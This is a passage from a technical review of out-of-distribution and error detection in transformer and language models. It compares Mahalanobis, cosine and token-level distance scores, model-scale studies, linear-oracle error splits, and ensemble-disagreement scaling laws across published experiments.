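Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, tested intent classifiers, which sort requests to a digital assistant into the actions it supports. Their main dataset, CLINC150, has 150 supported intents and a set of OOD requests that match none of them. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the intents and computed the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance. This distance reached an AUROC of 0.984, compared with 0.971 for softmax confidence from the same kind of model, and reduced the FPR@95 from 12.5% to 7.3%.

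They attribute this result to the geometry of the features. After fine-tuning, the 150 class means were nearly perpendicular and almost equal in length, and requests lay close to the mean of their class. The ID features therefore varied mostly along about 150 directions. OOD requests deviated more in the remaining directions, where the Mahalanobis distance gives deviations extra weight. Euclidean distance did far worse on the same features, so it masked much of the difference between ID and OOD requests. RoBERTa did not show this pattern before fine-tuning.

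The label-free Mahalanobis distance performed about as well as the class-conditional one, and its performance dropped less when there was less training data. Some of the remaining errors were mistakes in the dataset's labels. Others involved requests close to a supported intent. For example, the detector accepted "read my friend's text message", although the assistant could only send messages.

### Frozen RoBERTa and changes of domain

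Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, asked whether fine-tuning was necessary. They computed Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances on frozen RoBERTa features for eight pairs of datasets from different domains. Seven pairs used 20 Newsgroups (posts to online discussion groups) as the reference, with OOD texts that included film reviews, image captions and requests to an assistant. The eighth pair used IMDB (full-length film reviews) as the reference and SST-2 (single sentences from reviews) as the OOD set.

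The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on all eight pairs and an FPR@95 of 0% on six. Fine-tuning made detection worse. The best fine-tuned model had an FPR@95 of 24.8% when the OOD set was RTE, a set of short passages for testing logical inference. Uppaal and colleagues explain that frozen RoBERTa places each domain in its own cluster, while fine-tuning splits the reference cluster into one cluster per class, so OOD texts can end up between these class clusters.

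On the seven newsgroup pairs, pooling with the classification token and pooling with the mean over tokens gave nearly identical results. But the scores were so close to perfect that there was little room for a difference to appear.

These pairs may also be too easy. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, point out that newsgroup posts are much longer than the texts in SST-2 and RTE. They scored texts by their probability under Llama 2 7B, treating improbable texts as OOD. With SST-2 as the OOD set, the AUROC was 0.008, because a text's probability is the product of its token probabilities, which makes long texts less probable than short ones. Reversing the ranking would give 0.992, so a score that mostly measures length can nearly match RoBERTa on this pair. Length does not explain the 0.990 that frozen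 RoBERTa reached on IMDB, whose reviews are also long, since the reversed ranking would reach only 0.245 there.

Frozen features did much worse when the domain stayed the same. Uppaal and colleagues split a dataset of news articles by topic, with some topics as ID and the others as OOD:

| Features | Mahalanobis AUROC | Nearest-neighbour AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen RoBERTa | 0.550 | 0.816 |
| Fine-tuned on the ID topics | 0.877 | 0.925 |

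The nearest-neighbour result on the same frozen features shows that much of the Mahalanobis distance's failure came from masking a difference that was present in the features. The ID topics overlapped heavily, with mean vectors only 3 degrees apart on average, while articles lay about 9 degrees from the mean of their own topic. The distance to the nearest topic mean was therefore hardly more informative than the distance to the centre of the whole domain.

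The two papers reach different conclusions about fine-tuning because they tested different shifts. CLINC150's OOD requests resemble its ID requests in length and style, so a detector has to recognize an unfamiliar intent, and fine-tuning on intents makes differences between intents larger. A detector can easily spot a change from newsgroup posts to image captions without fine-tuning.

### LLaMA from 7B to 65B parameters

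Liu and colleagues repeated both kinds of test on frozen LLaMA models with 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters, using the last token's vector. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every size when SST-2 or 20 Newsgroups was the reference and other domains were OOD. RoBERTa-large had already reached 0.971 and 0.998 on the same two references, so larger models had little room to improve far-OOD detection.

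For near-OOD detection, they took the banking requests from CLINC150 and treated half of the intents as ID and the other half as OOD. The table gives the AUROC:

| Score | 7B | 13B | 30B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.896 | 0.905 | 0.895 | 0.951 |
| Cosine distance | 0.891 | 0.903 | 0.910 | 0.956 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.720 | 0.739 | 0.733 | 0.823 |
| Energy | 0.722 | 0.713 | 0.724 | 0.826 |

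Liu and colleagues describe a dramatic improvement at 65B. The Mahalanobis FPR@95 fell from 56.8% at 7B to 25.5% at 65B, but the 30B model was no better than the 13B model, so the improvement depends mainly on the 65B model. The pattern was similar for travel requests, with Mahalanobis AUROCs of 0.895 at 7B, 0.942 at 13B, 0.926 at 30B and 0.959 at 65B.

The softmax and energy scores were at a disadvantage in this comparison. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of exp(logit) over the classes. A frozen language model has no logits for intents, so Liu and colleagues used the logit of the first token of each class name. The model had not been trained to answer a request with the name of its intent, so these logits are poor evidence of how well a request fits any class. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on this task, softmax confidence reached 0.936 and the Mahalanobis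 distance 0.958, which reduced the gap between them from 0.18 to 0.02.

Fine-tuning also raised the 7B model to the level of the frozen 65B model on banking requests. A fine-tuned RoBERTa-large reached only 0.821 on these requests, compared with the 0.984 that Podolskiy and colleagues reported for RoBERTa on all of CLINC150. Researchers call both tasks near-OOD, but separating "bank balance" from "bill balance" is harder than separating supported requests from a broad mixture of unsupported ones. Even the fine-tuned LLaMA sometimes confused these two intents.

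#### Generative and discriminative fine-tuning

This fine-tuning was generative. It trained the model to write the class name after the request and applied the next-token loss only to the tokens of that name. Discriminative fine-tuning instead replaces the language-model head with a new classifier. Liu and colleagues compared the two on SST-2. All the detection scores were consistently better with generative fine-tuning, especially the distance-based ones. Both methods produced class clusters in the ID features, but only generative fine-tuning kept the OOD texts clearly apart from them.

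The frozen model already had an AUROC of 0.991 with this reference, so the experiment shows that generative fine-tuning preserves detection performance, but not that it improves it. Liu and colleagues did not run the same comparison on banking requests, where detection had much more room to improve.

#### Small samples and low precision

Cosine distance did about as well as the Mahalanobis distance. Liu and colleagues attribute this to isotropic embeddings, but the section on embedding geometry gives reasons to doubt that explanation. Cosine distance has a clearer advantage when there are few examples. With one example per class, every example is its own class mean, so all deviations are zero and there is no covariance to estimate. In this setting, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.5 on banking requests, compared with 0.905 for cosine distance.

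With SST-2 as the reference, converting the frozen 7B model to 8-bit precision lowered the Mahalanobis AUROC from 0.991 to 0.955.

### New topics and false answers

In intent classification, every OOD request that the detector accepts leads to an error, because the classifier can only choose among supported intents. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is therefore the same task as detecting errors on them. The two tasks differ in open-ended generation. A chatbot may correctly answer a question on a subject missing from the reference dataset, because its pretraining covered that subject. It may also give a false answer on a familiar subject. For example, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" has the same topic and form as the correct sentence about Canberra, so there is little reason to expect it to be farther from a reference set of geography answers.

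Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, distinguish uncertainty about a query from uncertainty about a particular answer to it. A distance computed from the prompt alone measures uncertainty about the query. It gives every answer to the same question the same score, so it cannot separate a true answer from a false one. They also note that a language model produces a new probability distribution at every token and has no fixed list of possible answers. Results from datasets of short requests with fixed labels therefore provide little evidence about errors in long answers.

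Even recognizing a new kind of question can be hard in generative tasks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on simple arithmetic word problems and used five other sets of word problems as near-OOD data (*Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, 2024). The Mahalanobis distance on averaged token vectors had an AUROC of 0.603 for the questions and 0.445 for the answers.

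Detection is difficult partly because similarity between sentence embeddings is a poor guide to similarity between mathematical problems. In one example, "2+3+4=?" was closer to an algebraic expression with powers (cosine similarity 0.83) than to "8-0+9=?" (0.65). Answers are also hard to separate, because unrelated problems can have the same answer and models write answers with very few distinct symbols. In one set of easy arithmetic tasks, the 16,136 answer tokens included only 14 distinct ones.

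Wang and colleagues did much better by measuring how the Mahalanobis distance f_l changes from layer to layer, averaged over the L layers:

TV score = (1/L) Σ_l |f_l − f_(l−1)|

The near-OOD AUROC rose to 0.926, so the model's layers did contain information that distinguishes near-OOD from ID problems. But across both sets together, the score's rank correlation with answer correctness (Kendall's τ, where 0 means no relation) was only 0.16. A detector can be very good at recognizing a new type of problem and still predict poorly which answers are wrong.

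Zhang and colleagues found that scoring the answer to a question can reveal that the question is unfamiliar when scoring the question itself does not. They divided a text's probability under the base model by its probability under a fine-tuned version, so a high ratio indicates text unlike the fine-tuning data. On CLINC150, this ratio had an AUROC of 0.917 without using labels, compared with 0.982 for Podolskiy and colleagues' method, which uses labels.

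Another experiment tested a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on mathematics, with everyday yes-or-no questions as the OOD data. The ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 0.13, which means the everyday questions usually scored as more familiar than the maths problems. The ratio for the generated answer had an AUROC of 0.61. The model often responded to everyday questions with needless calculations, which made the answers easier to identify as unusual.

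### Token-level distances in generated answers

*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) adapted the Mahalanobis distance to detect errors in generated text. The distance needs a reference set, but a language model's pretraining data is enormous and usually secret. The reference set was therefore the model's own answers to training questions, limited to those that a quality measure rated as good enough. A large distance then means that an answer is unlike the model's good answers. Each training answer must be assessed to make this selection, but the method worked worse without it. *LPDS* (2026) uses a narrower reference set of the same kind. It compares a response to one variation of a problem with responses to variations that the model answered correctly.

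Vazhentsev and colleagues compute the distance for each generated token and then average the distances, instead of averaging the vectors first. If D is the squared Mahalanobis distance to a fixed mean, and z̄ is the average of n token vectors z_i, then

(1/n) Σ_i D(z_i) = D(z̄) + average squared distance of the tokens from z̄

where the last term uses the same covariance. Two tokens at +3 and −3 along a whitened direction average to 0, so the averaged vector looks perfectly ordinary, while the average of the two squared distances is 9. Averaging the vectors first can thus cancel out unusual tokens.

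The metric was the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if rejecting the most uncertain answers improves quality no more than rejecting answers at random, and 1 if the order of rejection is perfect. On Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, distances computed on averaged vectors usually scored around 0 or below. Token-level distances scored higher on nearly every dataset, mostly with features from middle layers.

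Because the best layer varies by task, they trained a linear regression to predict answer quality from the distances at all layers. The table shows the prediction rejection ratio on Llama 3.1 8B for the probability of the whole answer, for this regression on relative Mahalanobis distances, and for a regression that uses both:

| Dataset | Answer probability | Distances | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
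| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

On TriviaQA, which mainly tests recall of facts, combining distances with the answer's probability barely improved detection over the probability alone. Distances helped most on mathematics and exam questions. This may be because they identify kinds of question the model tends to get wrong, which would help on a mixture of exam subjects but not in telling whether a particular factual claim is false.

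The regression also depends on its training tasks. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained it on other datasets, the combined score on TruthfulQA fell from 0.35 to 0.12, well below the score for answer probability alone. A different method of combining the two did better, with 0.28 on TruthfulQA and 0.77 on MMLU. The computational overhead was 5% to 8% on top of normal generation, compared with 315% to 700% for methods that sample several answers.

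Long answers can mix true and false claims, so the experiments also scored individual claims written by Mistral 7B. Distances separated false claims from true ones with an AUROC of 0.647, slightly above the 0.620 of a simple probability score. A more refined probability score reached 0.716 on its own and 0.750 when combined with distances.

Other recent methods train a classifier on the hidden states (the model's internal token vectors) of answers labelled true or false, instead of measuring density. The classifier can use any direction that separates the two groups, including one along which false answers are not unusual. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) found that supported and unsupported answers clustered only partially in two-dimensional projections of these states, although its trained classifiers detected unsupported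 answers well.

The benefit of adding hidden states depends on the baseline. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) combined the information in a model's outputs into a strong baseline, then added hidden states. This raised the AUROC by about 0.039 on multiple-choice questions but by only 0.004 on open-ended generation. Some of the gain that Vazhentsev and colleagues obtained over answer probability may therefore be due to a weak baseline.

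## Experiments that vary model size and pretraining data

With frozen LLaMA features, near-OOD detection improved mainly at the largest size, so those results do not establish whether larger backbones are reliably better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Two studies that varied the backbone more systematically reached opposite conclusions. Barkley and colleagues conclude that scale makes frozen features good enough for simple detectors to work without labels. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that scale does not fix the basic fault, because having unusual features is not the same as coming from another distribution.

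### Two detectors that need no labels

Barkley and colleagues tested 59 pairings of a backbone with a detection task, 51 in vision and 8 in language, using ten backbones in all. For each pairing, they fitted two detectors to the frozen features of unlabelled in-distribution training data.

One detector is the label-free Mahalanobis distance. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model, a network that learns to remove artificial noise from data, on the same features. From this network it estimates s(z), the direction and rate at which the log density of the features rises fastest at z. It then computes

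T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z), where κ(z) = −Σ_i ∂s_i/∂z_i

The numerator measures how steep the log density is at z, and κ measures how sharply it curves. The two are equal when averaged over the ID distribution. ReSCOPED estimates how T is distributed over the training features and flags inputs with rare values of T, whether high or low.

Barkley and colleagues chose these detectors because one uses a single covariance for the whole dataset while the other measures the density near each point. On simple data, however, they nearly coincide. If the features follow a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, then s(z) = −z and κ(z) = d, so

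T(z) = ‖z‖² / d

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by d. The detectors can differ substantially only when the features depart from this case, for example by forming clusters or having very unequal variances.

### Three sizes of DINOv3

The cleanest test of size compares the small (S), base (B) and large (L) versions of DINOv3, which Meta trained on the same image collection. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC:

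| Reference and OOD set | Mahalanobis S | B | L | ReSCOPED S | B | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 | 0.864 | 0.919 | 0.969 |
| ImageNet-200, SSB-Hard | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.865 | 0.617 | 0.829 | 0.855 |
| ImageNet-200, NINCO | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 | 0.612 | 0.838 | 0.910 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.983 | 0.994 | 0.968 | 0.969 |

Both detectors improved with every increase in model size on all three near-OOD pairs. The larger versions also output more features per image, so the comparison does not separate the effect of more parameters from the effect of a larger feature space.

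With CIFAR-100 as the reference and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, ReSCOPED reached 0.943 on the large DINOv3. Fort and colleagues needed labels and full fine-tuning to reach 0.96 on this pair, and Ren and colleagues got only 0.67 with the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance on an older frozen ViT. Frozen features therefore now provide much of the gain that once came from fine-tuning on this benchmark.

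The ImageNet-200 results leave more room for improvement than their AUROCs suggest. If ID and OOD scores followed normal distributions with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.908 would correspond to an FPR@95 of about 41%, and 0.865 to about 53%.

SVHN is an exception to the benefit of model size. The Mahalanobis AUROC fell slightly with each increase in size, from 0.997 to 0.983 overall. Detection was still very good, but a larger backbone evidently does not move every kind of unfamiliar image farther from the reference data.

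### Qwen3 and BERT

For language, Barkley and colleagues averaged the token vectors of each text and tested the detectors on CLINC150 and SST. The SST task takes sentences from film reviews as the reference and texts from other collections as the OOD set. The AUROCs were:

| Backbone | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
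| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

Larger models did better on CLINC150, where the OOD requests resemble the supported ones. On SST, the Mahalanobis distance worked best with BERT, which is much older and smaller than any of the Qwen3 models, and Qwen3-1.7B did slightly worse than Qwen3-0.6B.

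Barkley and colleagues say the Qwen3 results rival or exceed those of methods that use fine-tuning and labels. This is true for the BERT-based methods in their comparison, the best of which reached 0.821 on CLINC150. They did not include Podolskiy and colleagues' RoBERTa, which was fine-tuned with intent labels and had reached 0.984 on the same dataset.

### Whether the two detectors converge

Not all of the 59 pairings support the claim that detector choice stops mattering as models grow. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and on CLINC150, the detectors were within 0.006 of each other at every size of DINOv3 and Qwen3, so there was almost no gap for scale to close. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the gap widened from 0.003 with the small DINOv3 to 0.014 with the large one.

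The other tasks provide the evidence for convergence. On ImageNet-200, the average gap fell from 0.093 to 0.037 to 0.005 as DINOv3 grew, although the better detector changed from Mahalanobis to ReSCOPED and back. On SST, ReSCOPED trailed by 0.175 with the smallest Qwen3 model and by 0.002 with the largest.

The two detectors could also score equally while both fail to use some of the information in the features. Both learn only from ID data, so they could give too little weight to the same differences. Detecting this requires comparing them with a method that has access to OOD examples.

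### Changing the pretraining data

Barkley and colleagues also compared four backbones of the same ViT-B size. These are the Mahalanobis AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the reference:

| Backbone | CIFAR-100 as OOD set | SVHN as OOD set |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | 0.869 | 0.942 |
| DINO, first version | 0.895 | 0.761 |
| DINOv2 | 0.952 | 0.829 |
| DINOv3 | 0.923 | 0.990 |

DINOv3 was pretrained on about 1.7 billion images, compared with 142 million for DINOv2. It was much better than DINOv2 at detecting SVHN but worse at detecting CIFAR-100. The average AUROC over nine tasks rose from 0.961 for the first DINO to 0.975 for DINOv2 and 0.990 for DINOv3. Nearly all of that rise comes from the two tasks in the table, because all three models scored at least 0.996 on the other seven. The versions also differ in training method, so neither the gain on SVHN nor the loss on CIFAR-100 can be attributed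 to the amount of data alone.

Li and colleagues compared 54 image models spanning nine architectures and six pretraining setups. They used softmax confidence to separate ImageNet-1k from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from ImageNet-21k classes that do not overlap in meaning with the 1,000 ImageNet-1k classes. Among weaker models, detection of ImageNet-OOD images improved roughly in line with classification accuracy. Above about 75% accuracy, the results varied more, and pretraining data made a larger difference.

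The best ViT and ConvNeXt models (ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional design) were clearly better at detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) images than other models with almost the same accuracy. Their pretraining data had included ImageNet-21k, the source of the OOD images. More pretraining data can therefore raise a benchmark score by making the supposedly unfamiliar images familiar to the model.

### Splitting a detector's error

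To find out why detectors fail, Li and colleagues compared them with an oracle, a linear classifier trained on the features of both ID and OOD examples and tested on held-out examples. The oracle shows how well a linear rule can separate the two sets, but it can't be used as an ordinary detector because training it requires samples of the OOD inputs it is supposed to detect.

They computed three AUROCs for each backbone and OOD set:

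- A_all is the AUROC of the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance on all features.
- A_sel is its AUROC on selected features. Li and colleagues found the principal components of the ID and OOD features together, and kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever number gave the highest AUROC.
- A_oracle is the AUROC of the linear classifier.

The detector's error then splits as follows:

1 − A_all = (1 − A_oracle) + (A_sel − A_all) + (A_oracle − A_sel)

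Li and colleagues attribute 1 − A_oracle to indistinguishable features and A_sel − A_all to irrelevant features. The remainder has other causes.

A small example shows how each part arises. Suppose one feature follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 for ID inputs and 2 for OOD inputs. Ten more features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for both. The distance from the ID mean has an AUROC of about 0.70 on all eleven features and 0.86 on the informative one alone, while the best linear classifier reaches 0.92:

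| Part of the error | Size | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable features | 0.08 | The two distributions overlap |
| Irrelevant features | 0.16 | Ten features add only random variation |
| Remainder | 0.06 | Distance treats −2 and 2 as equally unusual |
| Total | 0.30 | |

The remainder in this example exists because the classifier has learned which side of the mean the OOD inputs lie on, and a distance from the ID data does not measure this.

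#### Results on ImageNet classifiers

Li and colleagues first applied the split to two residual networks and two ViTs trained on ImageNet-1k, with ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist as OOD sets. Selecting components raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the ViTs, irrelevant features accounted for almost all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

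The best choice of components depended on the OOD set. On ViT-S, using the first 32 components of ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD together improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist. Someone who deploys a detector does not know what the unfamiliar inputs will be, so they cannot choose the components this way in advance.

Existing corrections recovered little of the loss. The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM both use ID data in an attempt to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions. With the ViTs on ImageNet-OOD, they did barely better than the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, and sometimes did worse.

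The selection procedure keeps only leading components, so it would miss a signal in the low-variance directions that helped some of Janiak and colleagues' backbones. The part labelled irrelevant features may therefore understate how much a better choice of directions could recover. But choosing the number of components by their performance on the OOD set slightly inflates the gain.

In another experiment on ResNet-50 features, instead of selecting components, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the estimated within-class covariance with the identity matrix, much as covariance shrinkage does. With each step, the model fit the ID features less well, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose. The estimated covariance evidently magnified directions that did not help detection on this backbone.

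#### Twelve models up to DINOv2 ViT-G

To test whether scale removes these errors, Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on twelve models, from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-1k to the ViT-G version of DINOv2. The error from indistinguishable features fell with scale, but very slowly on ImageNet-OOD. Even with ViT-G, the linear oracle's error was above 5%.

Li and colleagues also found that, for each model, the best of six scores, including both Mahalanobis distances, softmax confidence and ViM, consistently performed worse than the oracle. Selecting components with the help of OOD data closed much of the gap, so irrelevant features still limited detection on the largest models.

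The FPR@95 of softmax confidence on ImageNet-OOD fell from 83.2% with ResNet-18 to 56.2% with DINOv2 ViT-G, which is still high.

### Feature collapse, masked differences and the linear oracle

Irrelevant features mask differences between the two sets of inputs. The features separate the sets to some extent, but the Mahalanobis distance gives too much weight to directions in which the sets do not differ. More generally, whenever the oracle beats a detector on the same features, the detector is masking a difference that a linear rule can detect.

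Indistinguishable features correspond less closely to feature collapse. Li and colleagues call the oracle's error irreducible and write that no feature-based method can detect the inputs that cause it. That claim is too strong because the oracle is linear, while many detectors are nonlinear.

Suppose 768 features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, and standard deviation 1 for ID inputs and 2 for OOD inputs. Every linear score, including the linear oracle's, then has an AUROC of 0.5, because both sets are symmetric around the same centre. The features still contain enough information for the Mahalanobis distance to separate the sets almost perfectly, because the squared distance from the centre averages 768 for ID inputs and 3,072 for OOD inputs, with little variation around either value.

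Some of the oracle's error may also come from limited training data or from the images themselves. A photograph can contain objects from both ID and OOD classes, and no backbone could assign such an image cleanly to one set. The oracle's error is therefore best treated as a rough upper limit on the error due to feature collapse in the final features. Collapse could contribute to ViT-G's error above 5%, but the error doesn't prove that collapse occurred.

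The oracle's AUROC can also overstate how well the features represent new classes. If two datasets differ in image compression or framing, the classifier can learn to tell them apart by those differences instead of by the unfamiliar objects.

Li and colleagues report a more convincing case of near-collapse in a small network. They trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats in a two-dimensional projection, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. The training task did not require the network to represent the difference between dogs and cats. Pretraining a backbone on a broad collection is much more likely to require that distinction, which fits the slow decline in the oracle's error with scale.

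### How far the two studies agree

The two studies differ much more in their conclusions than in their measurements. Both found that stronger backbones usually improve detection, but that substantial errors remain on hard near-OOD images even with the strongest backbone tested. Barkley and colleagues list harder shifts, where current features do not yet saturate performance, as future work.

Barkley et al. and Li et al. differ on whether the choice of detector still matters, largely because they made different comparisons. Barkley et al. compared two detectors fitted only to ID data and found that their results became similar. Li et al. compared ID-only detectors with methods that had access to OOD data and found that a gap remained. Both findings can hold, because two detectors can perform equally well while both fall short of what the features allow.

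The two studies also use different backbones and tasks. Barkley and colleagues did not train an oracle, and Li and colleagues did not test DINOv3. One reference set has 200 classes and the other has 1,000, which may change how hard it is to separate new classes from known ones. Training a linear oracle on the large DINOv3 model's features for ImageNet-200 and NINCO would show how much of the remaining error of 0.09 is due to masking.

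Overall, the evidence that larger-scale pretraining preserves information better is stronger than the evidence that simple heads are sufficient. Simple heads do become more effective with scale, but on hard near-OOD data they still don't use all the available information.

### Scaling laws for disagreement between models

Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, asked whether the disagreement among ensemble members, used to estimate epistemic uncertainty, changes predictably with scale. They measured disagreement as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If two models each assign probability 0.5 to both of two classes, the difference is zero because their predictions are identical. If one is certain of the first class and the other of the second, the difference is ln 2, the maximum for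 two models.

In image classifiers, average disagreement usually followed a power law in the number of training examples N:

disagreement ∝ N^γ

The exponent γ was usually negative, so disagreement fell as data increased. This included disagreement on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, which the models had not trained on. With one combination of training methods, which favoured flat regions of the loss, disagreement rose as data increased.

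The effect of model size was less consistent. Disagreement fell with size in ViTs, while in residual networks it rose with one estimation method and stayed roughly flat with another. When Rosso and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-2, a pretrained language model, disagreement stayed flat regardless of how much of the fine-tuning data they used. They suggest that the pretraining data was so extensive that the smaller fine-tuning set could hardly change disagreement.

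Less disagreement does not always make detection worse. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) reports experiments with small networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Wider networks disagreed less, and the average difference in disagreement between digits and pictures of clothing shrank, but the AUROC for telling the two apart improved slightly. AUROC depends only on how inputs rank, so dividing every score by ten would not change it.

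But disagreement can also become less informative as it shrinks. Kirsch grouped 24 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 into smaller ensembles and measured disagreement between the groups. As the groups grew, their averaged predictions became more alike, and the AUROC on SVHN slowly fell.

#### Visible and invisible uncertainty

A low level of disagreement can have two causes: the models may all be right, or they may all make the same mistake. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, separated these cases using the loss for predicting the next token. Part of this loss, E, is irreducible, because several continuations of a text may be reasonable. They treat the rest as epistemic, an interpretation that requires well-calibrated models, and divide it as follows:

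average model's loss − E = (average model's loss − ensemble's loss) + (ensemble's loss − E)

The first term on the right is visible uncertainty, the improvement from combining the models' predictions. With the averaging method they prefer, this term is zero when all the models agree, and it does not depend on the correct answer. The second term is invisible uncertainty, the error that remains after combining the predictions. If every model assigns the same wrong probabilities, all the reducible loss is invisible uncertainty.

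Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured this split in several families of language models. Delphi, an openly released family with three separately trained copies at each size, includes the largest models among the families trained in this way. The losses below are in nats per byte of text, with E set to 0.334, and the visible loss includes a correction for the small number of copies:

| Parameters per model | Total reducible loss | Visible loss | Visible share |
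|---|---|---|---|
| 447 million | 0.331 | 0.031 | 9.3% |
| 9.7 billion | 0.113 | 0.016 | 14.4% |

Disagreement fell by about half, but total reducible loss fell by two thirds, so disagreement made up a larger share of the remaining reducible loss. In Pythia, another open model family, that share rose from 8.1% at 14 million parameters to 11.7% at 405 million.

Across families, visible loss fell in proportion to N^(−γ), where N is now the number of parameters and γ is between about 0.08 and 0.20. Doubling a model's size therefore reduces disagreement by only 5% to 13%. Invisible loss had larger fitted exponents in every family, between 0.17 and 0.33. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues interpret the earlier results of Rosso and colleagues as scaling laws for visible loss only.

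The estimated shares depend on E, which nobody can measure directly. The value of 0.334 is the lowest loss on the text among the models Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested, so the true E is probably lower and the true visible shares smaller. With E = 0, the Delphi shares would be 4.6% and 3.6%, and the trend would reverse. They consider values from 0.260 to 0.334 plausible, and within that range the visible share rises with model size in every family. Their central extrapolations to a trillion parameters give visible shares of 13% to 33%, so most of the reducible loss would still be invisible.

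#### What the scaling laws imply for distance scores

None of these laws describes the distance between features, so they do not predict how the AUROC of a Mahalanobis score changes with scale. A distance score may detect an error that an ensemble misses. For example, five digit classifiers could all label a photograph of a cat as an 8 with the same confidence. Their disagreement would be zero, but the photograph's features could still lie far from those of any digit.

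Conversely, when feature collapse hides a difference from every distance score on one backbone, a separately trained model may still represent it. Distance scores and ensemble disagreement therefore fail in different cases, and an ensemble revealing a larger share of the uncertainty does not imply that distance scores capture more of it.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found more ensemble disagreement on unusual text (chess games, folk music in text notation, chemical formulas and formal mathematical proofs) than on ordinary web text, sometimes several times as much. They did not test whether disagreement identifies individual unfamiliar inputs.

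They did compare disagreement with a head on frozen features in a related task, predicting how much reducible loss a model has at each position in a text. They estimated the true loss by comparing the model's predictions with those of a stronger one. The head was a linear regression on the model's hidden states. The table gives R² for the largest models tested in each family, where 1 is perfect and a negative value is worse than always predicting the average:

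| Family | Ensemble disagreement | Entropy of one model | Linear head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| DataDecide | 0.27 | 0.13 | −0.08 |
| Qwen | 0.54 | 0.10 | −1.35 |
| Delphi | 0.35 | 0.12 | −1.59 |

The linear head had only 1,152 training positions per family, so its weak results do not show that the hidden states lack the information. The ensemble needed labelled examples only to set its scale. A density score might behave differently from a regression. In the small character-level models trained for the study, a single model's entropy predicted the loss better than disagreement did at every size.

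Training an ensemble takes less compute if its members share the first part of training and then continue separately, each with the data in a different order. In the character-level models, copies that separated halfway through training disagreed about 63% less than fully independent models. LoRA ensembles, which leave the shared weights fixed and train only small additions to them, had a quarter to half as much disagreement as full copies that separated at the same late point. Uncertainty heads on one frozen backbone share even more, since they all receive the same features, so their disagreement cannot reflect a difference that the backbone has removed.

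## Gaussian process heads on pretrained backbones

A distance score ranks inputs by how unfamiliar they are but leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged, so a system that uses one has two outputs to combine. A Gaussian process head both makes the prediction and estimates its uncertainty, which grows with distance from the training features.

### From distance to variance

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Before there are any data, the function's value at each point z of the feature space is a normal random variable, here with mean 0. A kernel k(z, z′) gives the covariance between the values at two points. The usual choice is the RBF kernel:

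k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / (2ℓ²))

The constant ℓ is the bandwidth. Two points much closer together than ℓ have a covariance near 1, so the function's value at one nearly determines its value at the other. The covariance is near 0 when the points are many bandwidths apart, and knowing the value at one is then almost no help in predicting the other.

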